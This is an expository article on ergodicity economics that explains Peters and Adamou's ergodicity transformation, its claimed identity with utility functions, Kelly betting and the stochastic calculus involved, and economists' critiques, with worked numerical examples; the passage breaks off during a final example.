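# The ergodicity transformation and its claimed link to utility functions

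## Why do expected value and growth over time come apart?

The ergodicity transformation is an increasing function of wealth, chosen to match how a person's wealth changes over time. Changes in the transformed quantity have the same average over one very long history as across all possible outcomes. Ole Peters and Alexander Adamou, of the London Mathematical Laboratory, use the function to find which risky option makes wealth grow fastest in the long run. They identify it with the utility function, which economists use to describe how people choose under risk. Some economists reject the larger claims of their research programme, ergodicity economics, but nobody disputes the arithmetic it starts from.

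### A bet that gains on average and loses over time

*The Ergodicity Problem in Economics* (Peters, 2019) introduces the problem with a fair coin. On heads a player's wealth rises by 50%, and on tails it falls by 40%. A player who starts with $100 is equally likely to have $150 or $60 after one toss, so the average is $105, a gain of 5%. The average grows by the same 5% in every later round. After 100 rounds, the average over all possible sequences of tosses is $100 × 1.05^100, or about $13,150.

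A single player, by contrast, tends to lose money over time. One head and one tail, in either order, multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. In a long run of tosses, heads and tails come up about equally often, so the player loses about 10% every two rounds, or about 5% a round (√0.9 ≈ 0.949). After 100 rounds with 50 heads, 0.9^50 of the stake remains, which is about 0.5%, or 52 cents of an initial $100.

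Both figures are correct, and a few very lucky sequences of flips account for the gap. To break even after 100 rounds, a player needs at least 56 heads, which happens about 14% of the time. More than half of the expected $13,150 comes from sequences with 71 heads or more, which occur about once in 60,000 attempts. In a blog post, Collins simulated 10,000 players and found a mean wealth of $16,697 after 100 rounds and a median of $0.52, with 86% of the players below their stake. One player held $117 million, which corresponds to exactly 71 heads and was 70% of all the money. Without that player, the mean drops to about $5,000. When Collins ran the game for 1,000 rounds, the mean fell to $24, because 10,000 players are far too few to reflect the calculated average over all sequences, which by then is more than 10^23 dollars.

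### Ergodic and non-ergodic quantities

The expectation value of a quantity is its average over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The time average is its average along one history as that history becomes very long. Peters calls a quantity ergodic if the two are equal. This is narrower than the mathematical use of the word, in which ergodicity is a property of a whole system, roughly that any one trajectory eventually visits every part of the space open to it. Peters and Adamou (2026) state in *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* that they mean only the equality of the two averages.

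Whether a quantity is ergodic depends on the wealth dynamics, the rule by which wealth changes over time. Changes in wealth do not depend on current wealth under additive dynamics, but are proportional to it under multiplicative dynamics. Peters and Gell-Mann (2014), in *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*, show the difference by starting with $1 and applying the same sequence of coin tosses to both. In the additive game, heads always adds 50 cents and tails always takes away 40 cents. In the multiplicative game, heads adds 50% of current wealth and tails takes away 40%.

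In the additive game, players gain money in the long run. The expected change is 5 cents a round, and by the law of large numbers the average change along a single history also converges to 5 cents. The change in wealth is therefore ergodic, although wealth itself is not, since its expected value keeps rising. Provided that players can go into debt along the way, they need only 45 heads in 100 tosses to come out ahead, and about 86% of them get at least that many. About 73% of players throw between 45 and 55 heads, which makes them richer in the additive game but poorer in the multiplicative one with the same tosses.

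In the multiplicative game, the change in wealth is no longer ergodic. With a $100 stake, the expected change is $5 in the first round and grows by 5% every round without limit, reaching about $626 in the hundredth. Along a single history, the average change per round is the final wealth minus the stake, divided by the number of rounds. This average tends to zero because wealth shrinks towards zero while the number of rounds increases.

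Taking logarithms repairs this, because the logarithm turns multiplication into addition. Write x for wealth. Each head adds ln 1.5 ≈ 0.405 to ln x and each tail subtracts about 0.511, whatever x happens to be. The change in ln x over T rounds is thus a sum of T independent terms with the same distribution, and the law of large numbers gives, with probability one,

[ln x(T) − ln x(0)] / T → ½ ln 1.5 + ½ ln 0.6 ≈ −0.053.

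The left side is the time average of the change in ln x, and the right side is its expectation value. They are equal, so the change in the logarithm of wealth is ergodic here. Its negative value correctly indicates a loss, since a change of −0.053 in ln x means that x falls by about 5%. Peters and Adamou call ln x the ergodicity transformation for multiplicative dynamics; for additive dynamics, the transformation is x itself.

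Expected wealth can still matter in the multiplicative game if people share their money, which a person deciding alone cannot do. If two players toss separate coins, then pool their money and split it equally after each round, their loss drops from 5% to about 0.2% a round. With three players the group's money grows by about 1.6% a round, and larger groups come closer to the expected 5% growth. Peters and Gell-Mann accept this use of expectation values, but they point out that the number of players must grow exponentially with the number of rounds for the group's average to keep up with the expectation value.

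### Utility

Mathematicians noticed long ago that expected wealth is a poor guide to choices, but they explained this by how people value money rather than by how wealth grows over time. Moscati's *The History and Methodology of Expected Utility* traces the early theory of expected value to Pascal, Fermat and above all Christiaan Huygens. In 1657 Huygens valued a choice between two closed hands, one holding three shillings and the other seven, at five shillings. In 1713 Nicolaus Bernoulli devised a dice game with an infinite expected payoff for which no sensible person would pay very much. Gabriel Cramer simplified it in 1728 to the coin game now called the St. Petersburg paradox. He suggested that people value money by the use they can make of it, and that the square root of the amount might capture this value.

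Nicolaus's cousin Daniel gave the idea its lasting form in a Latin paper of 1738, translated into English as *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (Bernoulli, 1954). He assumed that a small gain adds utility in inverse proportion to what a person already owns. A gain dx then adds b·dx/x to utility, for some constant b, so utility grows as the logarithm of wealth. He argued that a person should rank risks by the average utility of their outcomes. A player with $100 would then turn down Peters's coin toss, since ½ ln 150 + ½ ln 60 ≈ 4.55, which is less than ln 100 ≈ 4.61.

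This older version of expected utility theory takes as given a utility function that describes how much wealth is worth to someone, and the right choice follows from it. Peters and Adamou call this version "Laplacian", after Pierre-Simon Laplace, who revised it in the early nineteenth century. In one passage, Bernoulli had compared the expected gain in utility from a free lottery ticket with the utility lost by paying for it. Laplace instead deducted the ticket price from each outcome and then computed the expected net change in utility.

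John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern reversed the order in 1944. They began with a person's preferences between lotteries, meaning lists of outcomes with their probabilities, and asked what those preferences must be like for a utility function to exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists four axioms:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
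- Transitivity: someone who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: mixing A and B with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves the preference between them unchanged.

If a person's preferences satisfy the axioms, there is a function u(x) whose expectation value ranks all lotteries as the person does. The preferences determine u except for its unit and zero point, which can be chosen freely, as they are in the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales. HET Website's *The von Neumann-Morgenstern Expected Utility Theory* explains that the theory starts with preferences between lotteries and derives the utility of outcomes from them. Philosophers still disagree about whether these utilities measure anything real, such as the strength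 of a desire.

Versions of expected utility theory explain a refusal of the coin toss differently. For Bernoulli, a player should refuse the bet because utility is logarithmic. For von Neumann and Morgenstern, the refusal helps an economist infer the player's utility function, and a player who accepts the bet violates no axiom. Peters and Adamou match their transformation to the Laplacian version because the match there is exact. Peters also claims that expected utility theory tacitly assumes ergodicity, but Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020) dispute this in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*.

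### Growth as the goal

A growth-optimal choice is one that gives the highest time-average growth rate of wealth. Peters and Adamou state the criterion in terms of probability. Given enough time, the probability that the growth-optimal choice leaves a person richer than any alternative would becomes arbitrarily close to one. The criterion does not depend on how much the person enjoys money.

The best-known rule of this kind comes from J. L. Kelly's *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (1956), which imagines a gambler with a private wire that carries the results of baseball games while bets at even odds are still open. Each message is right with probability q and wrong with probability p. If the gambler stakes everything each time, the expected capital after N bets is (2q)^N times the starting sum, the highest of any plan. But the gambler goes broke the first time a message is wrong.

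Kelly let the gambler stake a fixed fraction ℓ of capital instead. The long-run growth rate is then, with probability one,

G = q log(1 + ℓ) + p log(1 − ℓ),

and it is highest at ℓ = q − p. With a wire that is right 60% of the time, the best stake is 20% of capital, and capital grows by about 2% a bet. A gambler who keeps to this fraction will, with probability one, eventually get ahead of a gambler who uses any other fixed fraction, and will stay ahead.

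The same reasoning applies to Peters's coin if the player may choose the stake. Every dollar at risk wins $1.25 on heads.

| Share of wealth at risk | Heads | Tails | Expected change per round | Long-run growth per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +12.5% | −10% | +1.25% | +0.6% |
| 20% | +25% | −20% | +2.5% | 0 |
| 40% | +50% | −40% | +5% | −5.1% |
| 100% | +125% | −100% | +12.5% | ruin |

The expected change rises in proportion to the stake. Long-run growth peaks at a 10% stake, falls to zero at 20% and is negative beyond that, because larger swings reduce compound growth by more than the higher average raises it. In Collins's simulation of the 10% stake, 95% of players were ahead after 1,000 rounds. Peters's version fixes the stake at 40%, so a player who maximizes long-run growth and can only accept or decline the bet will decline it.

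Kelly's gambler maximises the expected logarithm of his capital at every bet, as someone with Bernoulli's utility function would. Kelly denied that this had anything to do with how the gambler values money. The gambler uses the logarithm because it adds up over repeated bets, so the law of large numbers applies to it. Kelly compared him with a gambler whose wife allows him one dollar a week to bet and forbids him to reinvest his winnings. This second gambler's dynamics are additive, so he should maximise his expected winnings rather than the expected logarithm of his capital.

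Kelly also conceded that if the game stops after a set number of bets, the best stake does depend on how much the gambler values a fortune compared with being broke. Peters and Gell-Mann address a related worry about bets that happen only once. They argue that almost no real bet is isolated in time, because its result affects what a person can do next. Their exception is a player who will die right after the toss. This answers the objection that single bets need their own theory, but a person with ten more bets to make is still far from the limit in which the growth-optimal strategy is guaranteed to win.

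The arithmetic of compounding is much older than Kelly. Bernoulli used his logarithmic utility function to derive a rule for valuing a risk with equally likely outcomes. The value is the geometric mean of the fortunes the risk could lead to, minus the person's current wealth. He applied the rule to two players who own 100 ducats each and stake 50 on a fair game. Each player's position is worth √(50 × 150), less than 87 ducats, so by this measure each loses more than 13 ducats by playing. For Peters's coin the geometric mean is √(150 × 60) ≈ $94.87, which is the same 5% loss per round. Bernoulli interpreted the result in terms of utility and did not connect it with repeated play. Peters and Adamou trace Kelly's technique back to W. A. Whitworth's 1870 textbook, *Choice and Chance*.

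Peters was already using the coin in 2012, in *Time for a change*, a public lecture at Gresham College in London. His paper with the physicist Murray Gell-Mann, published in *Chaos* in 2016, paired additive dynamics with linear utility and multiplicative dynamics with logarithmic utility. Kelly had covered both cases in 1956, but Peters and Gell-Mann interpreted each function as a way to produce an ergodic quantity and promised a version for other dynamics. Peters sketched that version in 2019. Peters and Adamou give the full treatment in a paper they first posted in 2018 and most recently revised in September 2026. They show that, for any wealth dynamics with an ergodicity transformation v(x), maximising expected utility and maximising long-run growth lead to the same choices if a person's utility function u(x) equals v(x), up to its unit and zero point.

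## How is the ergodicity transformation found, and when does one exist?

The logarithm works for the coin toss, but other wealth dynamics need other functions. Peters and Adamou give a general method for finding them. The method works only if the dynamics meet a condition, which some ordinary cases do not.

### From the growth criterion to Brownian motion

Suppose a person must choose between two random wealth processes, x(t) and x*(t), that start from the same wealth. The growth-optimal choice is x(t) if the probability that it has gained more than x*(t) after a time Δt approaches one as Δt grows.

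The obvious way to apply the criterion is to compare the average gains per unit of time, Δx/Δt. This fails for many multiplicative processes, because Δx/Δt grows without limit for both options and there are no two numbers to compare. Peters and Adamou therefore replace wealth with an increasing function of wealth, v(x). Since both processes start at the same point, Δv is larger than Δv* exactly when Δx is larger than Δx*, so the ranking stays the same whichever increasing function they use. They look for one whose growth rate Δv/Δt meets two conditions:

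- Along a single history, the growth rate converges to a limit as Δt becomes very long.
- The growth rate is ergodic, so this limit equals its expectation value.

The first condition ensures that a single number describes each option in the long run. The second lets a person calculate that number from the probabilities over a short period, without following a history forever.

Both conditions hold if v has stationary and independent increments. Increments are stationary if changes over periods of equal length have the same distribution, whenever the periods begin, and independent if a change does not depend on earlier ones. The law of large numbers then applies to changes in v, as it did to changes in ln x in the coin toss. These properties are sufficient but not necessary for the two averages to agree.

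Mathematicians call processes with such increments Lévy processes. Some of them jump, but Peters and Adamou consider only those with continuous paths. By a standard theorem, the only continuous ones are Brownian motions with drift:

dv = α dt + β dW.

Here α is the average slope, β is the size of the noise, and dW is a tiny random step. Over a time T these steps add up to W(T), a normally distributed number with mean zero and standard deviation √T. Hence

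[v(T) − v(0)] / T = α + β W(T)/T.

The last term has standard deviation β/√T, which shrinks to zero as T grows, so the long-run growth rate is α. This rate can take a long time to show, because the accumulated drift αT exceeds the typical noise β√T only once T is greater than (β/α)². If α is 3% a year and β is 20%, that takes 44 years. Peters and Adamou expect their criterion to describe people poorly over periods so short that noise dominates.

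### From a function to dynamics, and back

The ordinary chain rule of calculus does not work for such noisy paths. Over a short time dt, the noise moves x by an amount of order √dt, and the square of that is of order dt, which is too large to ignore. Itô's lemma adds the missing term. If wealth follows dx = a(x) dt + b(x) dW, then

dv = [a v′ + ½ b² v″] dt + b v′ dW,

where primes denote derivatives with respect to x.

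Peters and Adamou use the lemma in both directions. In the first, they start from a function, such as a utility function from economics, and look for the wealth dynamics that suit it. They let v follow a Brownian motion with drift and write wealth as a function of v, which requires v(x) to have an inverse. Itô's lemma then gives

dx = [α x′(v) + ½ β² x″(v)] dt + β x′(v) dW.

In the second direction, they start from wealth dynamics with known a(x) and b(x). For v to be a Brownian motion with drift, both coefficients in dv must be constant:

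b v′ = β and a v′ + ½ b² v″ = α.

The first equation gives v′(x) = β/b(x), and integrating this gives v. Substituting it into the second gives the consistency condition

a = b (α/β + b′/2).

The noise term b(x) alone therefore determines the shape of v. The function is steep where the noise in wealth is small and flat where it is large, so the noise in v is the same at every level of wealth. The constant β and the constant of integration set only the unit and the zero point. The drift a(x) does not affect the shape, but it must have a form determined by b(x), in which only the ratio α/β is free.

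### Worked cases

| v(x) | Noise b(x) | Matching drift a(x) | Values v can take |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | β | α | all, if debt has no limit |
| ln x | βx | (α + β²/2) x | all |
| √x | 2β√x | 2α√x + β² | zero and above |
| (x^(1−η) − 1)/(1 − η) | βx^η | αx^η + ½ηβ²x^(2η−1) | bounded below if η < 1, above if η > 1 (for positive x) |
| e^x | βe^(−x) | αe^(−x) − ½β²e^(−2x) | above zero |

With constant noise, v′ is constant and v is linear. Since b′ = 0, the drift must also be constant, so the dynamics are additive.

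The transformation is the logarithm when the noise is proportional to wealth. If b = σx, then v′ is proportional to 1/x, and the condition is met by any drift proportional to wealth, μx, with α = μ − σ²/2. This process is geometric Brownian motion, the standard continuous model of multiplicative growth. *The Two Growth Rates of the Economy* (2020) gives its time-average growth rate as μ − σ²/2 and the growth rate of its expected value as μ. An investment with μ = 5% and σ = 20% a year grows at 3% a year in the long run. If σ is 40%, it shrinks at 3% a year, although its expected value still grows at 5%.

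For Cramer's square root, the first direction is easier. Wealth is x = v², so x′(v) = 2v and x″(v) = 2, which gives

dx = (2α√x + β²) dt + 2β√x dW.

One part of the drift depends on wealth and the other does not. Peters and Adamou see this as a mixture of additive and multiplicative dynamics, which is consistent with a function that grows more slowly than x and faster than ln x. They compare these dynamics with the Cox–Ingersoll–Ross model from finance, whose noise is also proportional to √x. But that model's drift is linear in x, so it generally fails the consistency condition.

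Isoelastic functions have slope x^(−η), so they correspond to noise proportional to x^η. At η = 0 and η = 1 the formulas reduce to the linear and logarithmic cases. At η = 2, doubling wealth quadruples the noise. In these equations η measures how fast the noise rises with wealth, whereas economists use it to measure how much a person dislikes risk.

In Peters and Adamou's exponential example, by contrast, the noise shrinks as wealth grows. The transformation, v = e^x, is convex, so an economist would call a person with this utility function risk-seeking. Under these dynamics, a poor person's wealth fluctuates widely and soon moves away from low levels, while high wealth tends to stay where it is. Someone who maximises expected e^x is therefore making wealth grow as fast as possible. Even so, wealth x grows only as the logarithm of time, because v grows in proportion to time.

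### Wages, savings and mixed choices

The 2018 version of Peters and Adamou's paper describes processes that have no suitable function as "likely to be pathological". One of them, however, is a simple model of a household that invests its savings and adds to them from its wages:

dx = (μx + y) dt + σx dW,

where y is the amount added each year. *A constraint on the dynamics of wealth concentration* (2022) models wealth in a similar way, with multiplicative financial returns and additive labour income. Feng, Jiang and Volkmer (2020), in *Geometric Brownian motion with affine drift and its time-integral*, list uses of the same type of process in finance and insurance, such as modelling the price of shares that pay dividends.

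The noise is σx, so the only candidate is the logarithm. But the logarithm needs a drift proportional to wealth, and μx + y is not proportional to wealth unless y is zero. Itô's lemma shows what goes wrong:

d ln x = (μ − σ²/2 + y/x) dt + σ dW.

With μ = 5%, σ = 20% and savings of $10,000 a year, the expected growth rate of ln x is 13% a year for someone with $100,000, 4% for someone with $1 million and 3.1% for someone with $10 million.

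If μ is greater than σ²/2, as it is here, wealth eventually becomes so large that wages hardly matter, and ln x grows at μ − σ²/2 in the long run. *A Study of UK Household Wealth through Empirical Analysis* (2021) gives the corresponding result in discrete time, that log wealth grows at the average log return if that average is positive. The logarithm therefore meets the first condition but not the second, because the expected growth rate over the next year is not the long-run rate.

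Another function does make the two averages agree in this case. It satisfies only the equation a v′ + ½b²v″ = α, so its expected change is the same at every level of wealth, but its noise may vary. It is roughly linear at low wealth, where wages dominate, and roughly logarithmic at high wealth. A process that fails the consistency condition therefore can't be transformed into a Brownian motion with drift, but it may still have an ergodic growth rate. However, the shape of this function depends on μ, σ and y. Two jobs with different wages would need different functions, and Peters and Adamou's comparison of growth rates requires the same v for both options.

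If μ is less than σ²/2, compounding alone would shrink wealth toward zero, but wages keep replenishing it, so its distribution settles into a fixed shape. *Wealth Taxation as a Drift Modification* (2026) derives this condition and shows that the distribution has a heavy upper tail. For μ = 0, *Long-run growth rate in a random multiplicative model* (2015) gives the exact form, an inverse gamma distribution. Because the distribution is fixed, the long-run growth rate of ln x is zero whatever the wages are. Doubling y doubles wealth at every point of the distribution, but the two jobs still rank equally by growth rate.

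The need for a single v also causes trouble when one option is additive and the other multiplicative. Suppose, ignoring noise, that someone with $100,000 can either add $10,000 a year or invest the money at 3%. The linear function suits the first option and the logarithm suits the second. The second option has no finite long-run rate when measured by x, and the first has a long-run rate of zero when measured by ln x. The original criterion still favours the investment because exponential growth eventually overtakes linear growth, though here that takes about 69 years. Over the first year, ln x rises by 0.095 with the fixed savings and by 0.03 with the investment, so a person who maximised its expected change year by year would start with the fixed savings, even though they lose in the long run.

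This problem does not arise in choices between two geometric Brownian motions, because the logarithm is an ergodicity transformation for both, whatever their values of μ and σ. The person only needs to compare the two values of μ − σ²/2.

### Functions with a bound

Peters and Adamou's main theorem states that any invertible utility function has a matching class of wealth processes, for which maximising the expected change in utility also maximises long-run growth. A problem for this is that a Brownian motion can reach any value, while many invertible functions have a limited range. For example, √x is never negative, and the isoelastic function for η = 2, 1 − 1/x, never reaches 1 at any level of wealth.

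An upper bound on the utility function makes wealth infinite in a finite time. With η = 2, no noise and α = 5% a year, a person who starts with one unit of wealth has 1/(1 − 0.05t) units after t years, which becomes infinite at 20 years. Noise makes the date random, but wealth is still certain to become infinite if α is positive. In 2018, Peters and Adamou acknowledged that their interpretation formally requires unbounded utility functions, but said this has no practical importance because actual wealth is always finite.

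If v has a lower bound, reaching it means ruin. When v starts a distance d above the bound and α is positive, the probability that it ever reaches the bound is e^(−2αd/β²). Peters and Adamou illustrate their exponential case with α = ½, β = 1 and a starting wealth of $1. This gives a probability of about 6.6%, and on the paths that reach the bound, wealth falls to minus infinity in a finite time.

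The current version of the paper deals with this by calculating the distribution of wealth only among paths that have not yet hit the bound. This describes the survivors correctly, but a person choosing today does not know whether they will be one of them. With a 6.6% chance of ruin, the probability of ending up richer than under a safe alternative cannot exceed 93.4%, but the growth criterion requires it to approach 100%. The survivors' v is also not an exact Brownian motion with drift, because paths that come close to the bound survive only by moving away from it, so among survivors v rises faster than α there.

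The theorem therefore holds without qualification only for functions that can take any real value. In the isoelastic family, these are the logarithm and, if debt is unlimited, the linear function. For other values of η, the match between function and dynamics holds only until v reaches its bound.

### Payments that arrive at an uncertain time

*Risk Preferences in Time Lotteries* (Berman and Kirstein, 2021) studies choices in which the amount of a payment is certain but its date is not. Suppose a lottery pays $20 after either one week or three weeks, with equal probability, and a new round starts after each payment. The average wait is two weeks, so over many rounds the player earns $10 a week. The expectation value of the growth rate is higher, at $13.33 a week, because it is the average of the two possible rates, $20 and $6.67 a week.

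The payments are additive, so the ergodicity transformation should be x itself, yet the two averages differ. No other function of wealth can make them equal in general, because it would change only the size of the payment, while the uncertainty is in the waiting time that the payment is divided by. In this example, the averages would agree if the player counted the $20 as $15. If the possible waits were one week and nine weeks, the player would have to count it as $7.20. The correction depends on the possible waits and their probabilities, which are not inputs to a function of wealth.

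When the payments are equal, the option with the highest time-average growth rate is the one with the shortest expected wait, so the expected delay ranks the options correctly. Berman and Kirstein therefore go too far in concluding that no criterion based on expected values can work when the uncertainty is about time.

A growth-optimal person should be indifferent between the lottery and a certain payment after two weeks. Expected discounted utility theory, the standard economic model of such choices, implies that everyone should prefer the lottery. Berman and Kirstein reanalysed an experiment by DeJarnette and colleagues in which 196 people chose between dates with different amounts of risk. Across ten settings, between 37% and 73% preferred the less risky date. This share tended to be higher when the riskier option's expected growth rate was further above its time-average growth rate. The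 results contradict the standard model but support growth-optimality only weakly. The two options had equal time-average growth rates in every setting, so growth-optimality does not explain why preferences shifted. Berman and Kirstein also cite surveys of animal experiments in which a wide range of species consistently preferred the uncertain delay.

### Estimating the transformation from data

The formula v′ = β/b(x) also suggests a way to estimate v when the equations are unknown. In *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments*, Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2023) developed such a method for reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to collect rewards. They plot the squared changes in the running total of rewards against the total, fit a smooth curve to estimate how the noise depends on the total, and integrate the reciprocal of the curve's square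 root to estimate v.

The researchers tested the method on the coin toss, letting the software choose how much to stake. Starting from 100, the median result after 1,000 rounds was close to zero with a standard algorithm, 5,645 when the algorithm learned from changes in the logarithm, and 17,517 when it learned from changes in the estimated function. These figures vary between training runs, so they do not show that the estimate is better than the logarithm. The transformation helped slightly in a simulated task of balancing a pole. In another simulated task, reaching a target with a robot arm, only the software trained with the transformation still worked after the researchers lengthened part of the arm.

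The method estimates only the noise and does not check whether the drift matches it. Given enough data from the household with wages and savings, it would return something close to the logarithm, with no sign that the consistency condition fails. It also needs a complete record of the running total before it can estimate anything. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) adds that researchers have so far applied the method only in relatively simple environments, and that in more complex ones the right transformation may depend on the situation and on the software's actions.

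## Is the transformation the same thing as a utility function?

Peters and Adamou place two conditions on the growth rate of v, and their central result also requires the person's utility function u to be v itself, apart from its unit and zero point. Under these three conditions, expected utility theory and growth optimality rank the options identically. This is because u = cv + k with c positive, so the expected change in u over a time Δt is c·Δt times the long-run growth rate, and the option with the highest growth rate also has the highest expected utility.

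The third condition is an assumption. The function v comes from the way wealth changes and u comes from a person's preferences, and the proof doesn't derive either from the other. The result's meaning depends on why anyone should expect the two functions to match.

The transformation and the utility function could share a mathematical form by coincidence. Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020) point out, in the supplement to their comment on Peters, that the same mathematics often appears in theories about time, about risk and about the interests of different people.

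Peters thinks the match explains where utility functions come from. In *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox* (2011), he argued that Bernoulli, by choosing the logarithm, had unknowingly calculated the long-run growth rate of multiplicative wealth. Peters added that Bernoulli can't have had growth in mind, because he also accepted Cramer's square root, which does not give that rate. But almost any smooth increasing function, including the square root, suits some dynamics, so finding a fit is not evidence by itself. The function has to fit the dynamics that the person actually faces, and it should change when those dynamics change. Peters and Adamou accept this as the test of their theory.

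The match can also serve as a rule about which utility function a person ought to have. Peters and Gell-Mann write that maximising the expectation value of a non-ergodic quantity "cannot be considered rational for an individual". Peters and Adamou add an evolutionary argument that growth-optimal people will accumulate the most resources and come to dominate. This predicts who will end up rich, but it gives no reason to want to be rich. In *Are economists getting choice theory all wrong because of ergodicity?*, the economist Akhil Rao (2021) observes that professional gamblers may well maximise growth while friends playing poker do not. He would accept that if people maximise a growth rate, they should use v, but he says that wanting growth is a psychological assumption like any other.

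### Lawson's axioms

Lawson (2022), in *Expected Growth Criterion*, sets out what a person's preferences must be like for the growth theory to describe them. Lawson applies close relatives of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms to whole wealth processes instead of lotteries, calling continuity the Archimedean axiom, and adds two more:

- Monotonicity: a process that gives at least as much wealth in every case and at every time is at least as good.
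- Ergodicity: the person ranks processes by the long-run growth rate of some function f of wealth.

Lawson sketches a proof that such a person maximises the expectation value of f, and that f is an ergodicity transformation. The ergodicity axiom determines the shape of f, which standard theory leaves open, by assuming that people rank options by growth. The theorem doesn't settle whether people do rank options this way, and an economist who doubts it will reject the axiom.

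The axioms also conflict with each other when growth is multiplicative. Lawson mixes two processes by putting part of a person's wealth in each. Suppose three accounts grow at 5%, 3% and 1% a year. The Archimedean axiom requires some mixture of the 5% and 1% accounts to be no better than the 3% account. But even one dollar at 5% eventually outgrows any sum at 3%, so every such mixture has a long-run growth rate of 5%. The ergodicity axiom therefore ranks every such mixture above the 3% account.

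Lawson suggests a way to reintroduce personal attitudes. If the dynamics imply an isoelastic function with parameter η, a person's own utility function could have the parameter λη, where λ measures individual caution. This would describe more people, but it would require giving up the claim that dynamics alone determine the utility function.

### Does expected utility theory need ergodicity?

Peters claims that expected utility theory tacitly assumes ergodicity. Doctor and colleagues reply that it makes no assumptions about time and that only Peters's theory needs ergodicity. Expected utility theory applies to a choice that one person makes once. Nobody has to receive the expected utility, and there may be no outcome that yields exactly that amount. Peters had objected that he does not share in the fortunes of his "multiverse clones". Doctor and colleagues answer that whenever people weigh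 a risk, they imagine outcomes that never happen.

This is a full answer for von Neumann and Morgenstern's version, in which the expectation value only represents preferences that satisfy their axioms. It is less complete for Laplace's version, which prescribes averaging utilities without deriving that rule from anything more basic.

Peters (2020) replied in the same journal and has since developed his criticism with the neurobiologist Oliver Hulme. In *Expected-utility maximizers don't maximize utility*, they argue that since more wealth always means more utility, anyone who ends up with less wealth than they could have had also ends up with less utility. Peters and Adamou go further, writing that someone who maximises expected utility is certain to lose utility over time unless u = v.

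That is true of a player with linear utility in Peters's coin toss, who accepts the bet and loses about 5% a round. But a more cautious player with logarithmic utility declines the bet and keeps the $100. So does a player with Cramer's square-root utility, though only narrowly, since the average of √150 and √60 is 9.997 and √100 is 10. Among players with isoelastic utility, only those with η below about 0.49 accept.

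Peters and Hulme's own example gives a similar result. An investor puts a multiple l of their wealth into shares, and can borrow or save at zero interest. In the long run, wealth grows at lμ − l²σ²/2, which is positive if l is between 0 and 2μ/σ². Peters and Hulme call this a small range and say that expected-utility maximisers outside it destroy their wealth. But an investor with isoelastic utility chooses l = μ/(ησ²), which is inside the range whenever η is above ½. With their figures of μ = 5% and σ = 20%, wealth grows at 3.1% a year for the growth-optimal investor (η = 1) and 1.7% for an investor with η = 3. Investors lose money only if η is below ½. At η = 0.4, for example, they lose 3.9% a year. The example therefore supports a weaker claim than theirs. Given enough time, the growth-optimal investor will almost certainly be richer than the other isoelastic investors, but most of them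 also gain.

Farmer, in *The Peters Paradox*, doubts that ergodicity has anything to do with the coin toss. He attributes the gap between the two averages to Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a logarithm is always below the logarithm of the average. For the coin toss, these are −0.053 and ln 1.05 ≈ 0.049 per round. Jensen's inequality explains why the numbers differ, but it takes the law of large numbers to explain why the lower one describes what happens to a single player in the long run.

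### Two investors

Economists were arguing about growth-optimal investing long before Peters. Lawson recounts that Harry Markowitz suggested in 1976 that analysts should not show investors any portfolio much riskier than the growth-optimal one, because a riskier portfolio would have larger swings and a lower long-run return. Others claimed that the logarithm was the only rational utility function. Paul Samuelson rejected this claim in papers published in 1971 and 1979. He and Robert Merton wrote in 1974 that the law of large numbers had tempted various writers to replace all other utility functions with the logarithm. Toda's *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience* (2023) quotes that passage and compares the two theories on a standard portfolio problem.

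An investor keeps a fraction θ of their wealth in shares, which follow geometric Brownian motion, and the rest in a safe asset with interest rate r. By Itô's lemma,

d ln x = [r + (μ − r)θ − ½σ²θ²] dt + σθ dW.

The bracket is the long-run growth rate. Setting its derivative with respect to θ to zero gives the growth-optimal share,

θ = (μ − r)/σ².

An expected-utility maximiser with isoelastic utility instead looks at the expectation value of x^(1−η) at some date T. Since ln x(T) is normally distributed, this has an exact formula, and maximising expected utility turns out to be the same as maximising

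r + (μ − r)θ − ½ησ²θ².

This is the certainty-equivalent growth rate, the guaranteed rate that the investor would find exactly as good as the risky portfolio. It is highest at

θ = (μ − r)/(ησ²).

The two shares agree only at η = 1. Neither share depends on the date T, so a longer horizon does not bring them closer.

We can compare a growth-optimal investor with a cautious one whose η is 3, using μ = 8%, r = 2% and σ = 20%. Both start with $100,000.

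| | Growth-optimal investor | Cautious investor |
|---|---|---|
| Share of wealth in stocks | 150% (with borrowed money) | 50% |
| Long-run growth per year | 6.5% | 4.5% |
| Median wealth after 25 years | $508,000 | $308,000 |
| Wealth after 25 years in a 1-in-20 bad case | $43,000 | $135,000 |
| Certainty-equivalent growth at η = 3 | −2.5% | 3.5% |

The growth-optimal investor has a 69% chance of being ahead after 25 years and an 84% chance after 100. The chance reaches 95% after about 270 years. Yet the cautious investor prefers the 50% portfolio at every horizon, and values 25 years in it the same as a guaranteed $240,000 at the end, compared with $54,000 for the 150% portfolio.

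Someone with η = 3 would turn down the 150% portfolio, even though it is almost certain to win eventually, because their utility has an upper limit and falls steeply as wealth approaches zero. Their expected utility therefore depends mostly on the bad cases. With the 150% portfolio, these become rarer relative to the alternative as time passes, but they also become worse, and the worsening has the larger effect.

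Toda concedes that this comparison will not persuade anyone who rejects expected utility theory. It does show that the theories' recommendations differ for most investors. Peters and Adamou suggest that a person's utility function reveals the dynamics they believe they face. For η = 3, the noise in those dynamics would grow with the cube of wealth. But the cautious investor in this example knows exactly how shares behave. Either this investor is making a mistake or they want something other than the fastest growth, and the mathematics does not determine which.

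### A higher growth rate that almost nobody wants

Doctor and colleagues give an example with three rounds and a starting wealth of $10,000. Option A divides wealth by 1,000 each round. Option B multiplies wealth by 10 each round, except for a 1-in-10,000 chance each time that it divides wealth by 10^200,000 instead. After three rounds, A leaves a thousandth of a cent. B leaves $10 million with 99.97% probability.

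A nevertheless has the higher growth rate. Measured in powers of ten, wealth changes by −3 a round under A and by an average of 0.9999 × 1 − 0.0001 × 200,000, or about −19, under B.

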